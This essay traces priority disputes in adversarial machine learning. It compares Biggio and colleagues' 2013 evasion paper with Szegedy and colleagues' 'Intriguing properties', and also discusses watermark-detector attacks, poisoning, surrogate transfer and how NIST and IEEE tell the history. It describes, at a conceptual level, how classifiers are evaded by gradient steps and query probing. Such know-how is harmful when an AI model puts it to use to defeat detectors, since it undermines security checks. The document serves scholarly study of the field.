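The original image scores 0, and the detector reports a watermark if the score is above 4. An attacker who moves every pixel one level out of 255 against the pattern gets (101, 99, 101, 99). This scores exactly 4, so the detector reports no watermark. The detector is a linear classifier whose weights are the secret pattern, and the attacker has moved the image against its gradient.

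An attacker who does not know a watermark's pattern but has access to a detector can still succeed by gradually changing the image until the detector's answer changes. Ingemar Cox and Jean-Paul Linnartz described attacks of this kind in 1998, and Lowd and Meek's attacker later explored spam filters in much the same way.

According to Quiring and colleagues, researchers in adversarial machine learning and digital watermarking worked in parallel and overlooked how similar their problems were. They showed that each field could use the other's defences. A watermarking defence that keeps track of past queries made it harder to copy a decision tree, and a method for diversifying classifiers helped to protect a watermark detector. The security researchers who complained that deep-learning researchers had overlooked their work had also missed the related work on watermarking.

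Watermark attacks weaken any claim that 2013 was the first time someone changed a detector's answer with a barely visible alteration, but they make the result for photographs only slightly less surprising. A watermark is faint by design, so its owner should expect that a faint change could remove it. The owner also chooses the pattern, whereas a network learns from examples what a bus looks like. Nothing about a bus's appearance would lead someone to expect the network to label it an ostrich after a change of two brightness levels per pixel.

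### Which claims to priority hold up?

Much of the disagreement about who was first disappears when people specify what each was first to do. For each claim, the table lists the earliest public work mentioned in the four accounts.

| Claim | Earliest public work | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evasion of a trained filter | Graham-Cumming's talk | Early 2004 |
| Formal analysis of evasion | Dalvi and colleagues | August 2004 |
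| Gradient attack on a nonlinear classifier at test time | Biggio and colleagues | September 2013 |
| Gradient attack on a neural network at test time | Biggio and colleagues | September 2013 |
| The same against a deep network | Szegedy and colleagues | December 2013 |
| Imperceptible changes to photographs that fool a trained classifier | Szegedy and colleagues | December 2013 |
| Successful transfer between models of the same type | Biggio and colleagues | September 2013 |
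| Successful transfer between different types of model | Szegedy and colleagues | December 2013 |
| The name "adversarial examples" | Szegedy and colleagues | December 2013 |

Credit for the gradient attacks must be limited to attacks at test time, because Biggio, Nelson and Laskov had already used gradients to poison the training data of SVMs in 2012, with a formula that covered nonlinear kernels. The security group did not invent the underlying calculation either. In the introduction to their paper on test-time attacks, Biggio and colleagues say their approach was inspired by Golland, who had shown twelve years earlier how to move an input of a nonlinear classifier towards the other class. They added an attacker with a limited budget, who repeats the step to push the score as far as possible towards the wrong class.

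Which paper came first also depends on whether the finding is about neural networks in general or deep networks in particular. Biggio and colleagues attacked networks with one hidden layer, which almost nobody would call deep. Szegedy and colleagues attacked AlexNet and a network with about a billion weights. ICLR's citation mentions the rise of deep networks but describes the finding as one about "neural networks". On that broader description the evasion paper came first, although it changed keyword counts, so nobody could have judged whether the changes were visible.

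The two sides make incompatible claims only about transfer. Goodfellow says in his 2018 notes that Szegedy and colleagues observed it first. Biggio and Roli say that the evasion paper contained "the first experiment showing that adversarial examples can be transferred", with the qualification that the surrogate and the target used the same learning algorithm and differed in their training data.

With that qualification, Biggio and Roli are right, since their group published its surrogate experiments three months before Szegedy and colleagues posted theirs. But earlier in the same history, Biggio and Roli also credit the evasion paper with first showing transfer between different learning algorithms. The paper does not support this, because every surrogate in it was of the same type as its target. Szegedy and colleagues did test different types, and found that digits altered to fool one of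 their linear classifiers also fooled their neural networks almost half the time.

Šrndić and Laskov had tried this even earlier, without success. In February 2013 they reported that a PDF file altered to evade a linear SVM did not evade an RBF one.

Goodfellow may have overlooked the surrogate experiments because Biggio and colleagues presented them as a test of what an attacker could do with limited knowledge. Szegedy and colleagues listed transfer among the "intriguing properties" of adversarial examples and gave it its own tables of results, so a reader looking for the origin of the idea would find it much more easily in their paper.

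Nobody disputes who named adversarial examples. *Intriguing properties* uses the term in its introduction, and Goodfellow says he coined it. Researchers have since applied it to older work, including 2004 work on spam.

### The claim about handwritten digits

The evasion paper does not support another of Biggio and Roli's claims, that it reported the first adversarial examples on MNIST digits against nonlinear learning algorithms. If the claim were correct, this would be the closest overlap between the two papers, because MNIST is the only data set that both groups used.

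In the digit experiment, however, Biggio and colleagues attacked "an SVM with the linear kernel". They attacked RBF SVMs and neural networks only in the PDF experiment. Biggio and Roli seem to have combined the data from the digit experiment with the classifiers from the PDF experiment.

The group's 2014 chapter, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, seems not to fill the gap, although its introduction gives the impression that it does. There Biggio and colleagues say that evasion and poisoning attacks work against SVMs with "both linear and non-linear kernels" in applications that include digit recognition and PDF malware detection. They do not specify in that sentence which attacks they used against which kernels, or on which data.

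The chapter's section on evading digit classifiers does not support the claim, because it repeats the 2013 experiment with the same linear kernel. A poisoning attack on a nonlinear digit classifier would not support it either, because poisoning involves tampering with the training data. The chapter also came too late, since Szegedy and colleagues had posted their paper in December 2013.

Szegedy and colleagues therefore published the first adversarial digits against nonlinear classifiers. They attacked two networks with two hidden layers and a classifier built on an autoencoder. The security group's method could have produced such digits. Han and Rubinstein later used gradient descent against RBF SVMs trained on digits, and it succeeded every time when γ was small. Biggio and Roli's claim is wrong about MNIST but would have been correct about PDF files.

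### What counts as the date of a discovery?

Which discovery came first depends partly on the event used to date each one. Biggio and Roli's timeline uses the date of peer-reviewed publication. Deep-learning researchers often use the first preprint, and Szegedy goes by his memory of when he noticed the effect.

| Event | Security group | Deep-learning group | Earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed publication | September 2013 | April 2014 | Security group, by almost seven months |
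| First public version | September 2013 | December 2013 | Security group, by three months |
| Posting on arXiv | August 2017 | December 2013 | Deep-learning group, by 44 months |
| Private observation | Probably early 2013 | 2011 or 2012 | Deep-learning group, by one or two years |

The date of the security group's private observation is an inference. Šrndić and Laskov's paper on the RBF detector, which prompted the attack, came out in February 2013. Biggio and Roli may have seen a draft before then, because Laskov had already worked with Biggio on the poisoning paper. The poisoning paper suggested in 2012 that its method might be useful for evasion, so the general idea was in print before the group carried it out.

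Private observation is a poor basis for credit. The people involved disagree about when Szegedy made his observation, and nobody outside Google and its collaborators could have tested or used an unpublished result. Private observations matter mainly for judging whether one group copied the other, which Goodfellow's 2012 email makes unlikely.

The arXiv dates are even less useful, because comparing them makes it look as though the evasion paper came second.

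The date of the first public version is the fairest test of which paper came first, because other researchers could read and check the work from then on. Biggio and Roli's rule puts the papers in the same order but more than doubles the gap between them. It also moves Szegedy and colleagues' paper into 2014, which makes the two discoveries look further apart in time than they were.

### The two Test of Time awards

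Members of each group have won an award from a major conference, but neither award settles who discovered gradient-based evasion. ICML gave its 2022 *Test of Time Award* to Biggio, Nelson and Laskov for *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, which the committee called "one of the earliest and most impactful papers on the theme of poisoning attacks", according to AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced* (2022). The award therefore recognizes work on tampering with training data and does not cover altered test inputs.

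ICML gives this award to one of its own papers from ten years earlier. ICLR's chairs likewise considered only papers from ICLR 2013 and 2014. The evasion paper appeared at ECML PKDD, so it was not eligible for either award. The awards are good evidence that both lines of research were influential, but not of which came first.

ICML also gave an honourable mention in 2022 to *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* by Quoc Le and colleagues. The paper introduced the billion-weight network, trained on YouTube images, that Szegedy and colleagues fooled with slightly altered pictures of cars.

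### How reference works tell the story now

Newcomers are likely to learn this history from a reference work rather than the original papers. The 2025 taxonomy that Vassilev and colleagues wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives a different version from the one on a topic page from the IEEE, the international engineering association.

NIST's taxonomy is close to Goodfellow's account. It credits both groups with independently discovering the gradient method in 2013, and Szegedy and colleagues with the attack on deep image classifiers and the name "adversarial examples". It traces attacks on linear spam filters to 2004. The taxonomy uses both terms, calling the attack "evasion" and the altered input an "adversarial example".

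The taxonomy mistakenly traces evasion attacks to 1988 and the work of Michael Kearns and Ming Li. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li studied an adversary who corrupts the examples given to a learning algorithm, which is poisoning by the taxonomy's own definitions. They assumed that this adversary had unlimited computing power and knew everything the algorithm had done so far, and asked how many corrupted examples the algorithm could tolerate.

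Biggio and Roli call the 2004 paper by Dalvi and colleagues the very first work in adversarial machine learning, a field in which they include poisoning. This leaves a gap in their history, because Kearns and Li had analysed a malicious adversary in the training data sixteen years earlier. Kearns and Li's work is a strong candidate for the field's first theory, though not for its first practical attack, since they did not attack a real system.

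NIST also says both 2013 methods require full access to the model. This leaves out the security group's experiments with surrogates, in which the attacker could see the labels the target gave to inputs but not the trained model or its training data. When the taxonomy introduces transfer as a way to attack a model from outside, it cites three other works and neither of the 2013 papers, although both groups had reported transfer.

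The IEEE's *Adversarial Machine Learning* page credits Szegedy and colleagues with establishing the field's "central observation" in 2013, that imperceptible changes can make a neural network give a completely wrong answer with high confidence. The credit is fair for imperceptible changes. The high-confidence part fits Biggio and colleagues better, because they aimed for high-confidence errors, while Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would alter the label.
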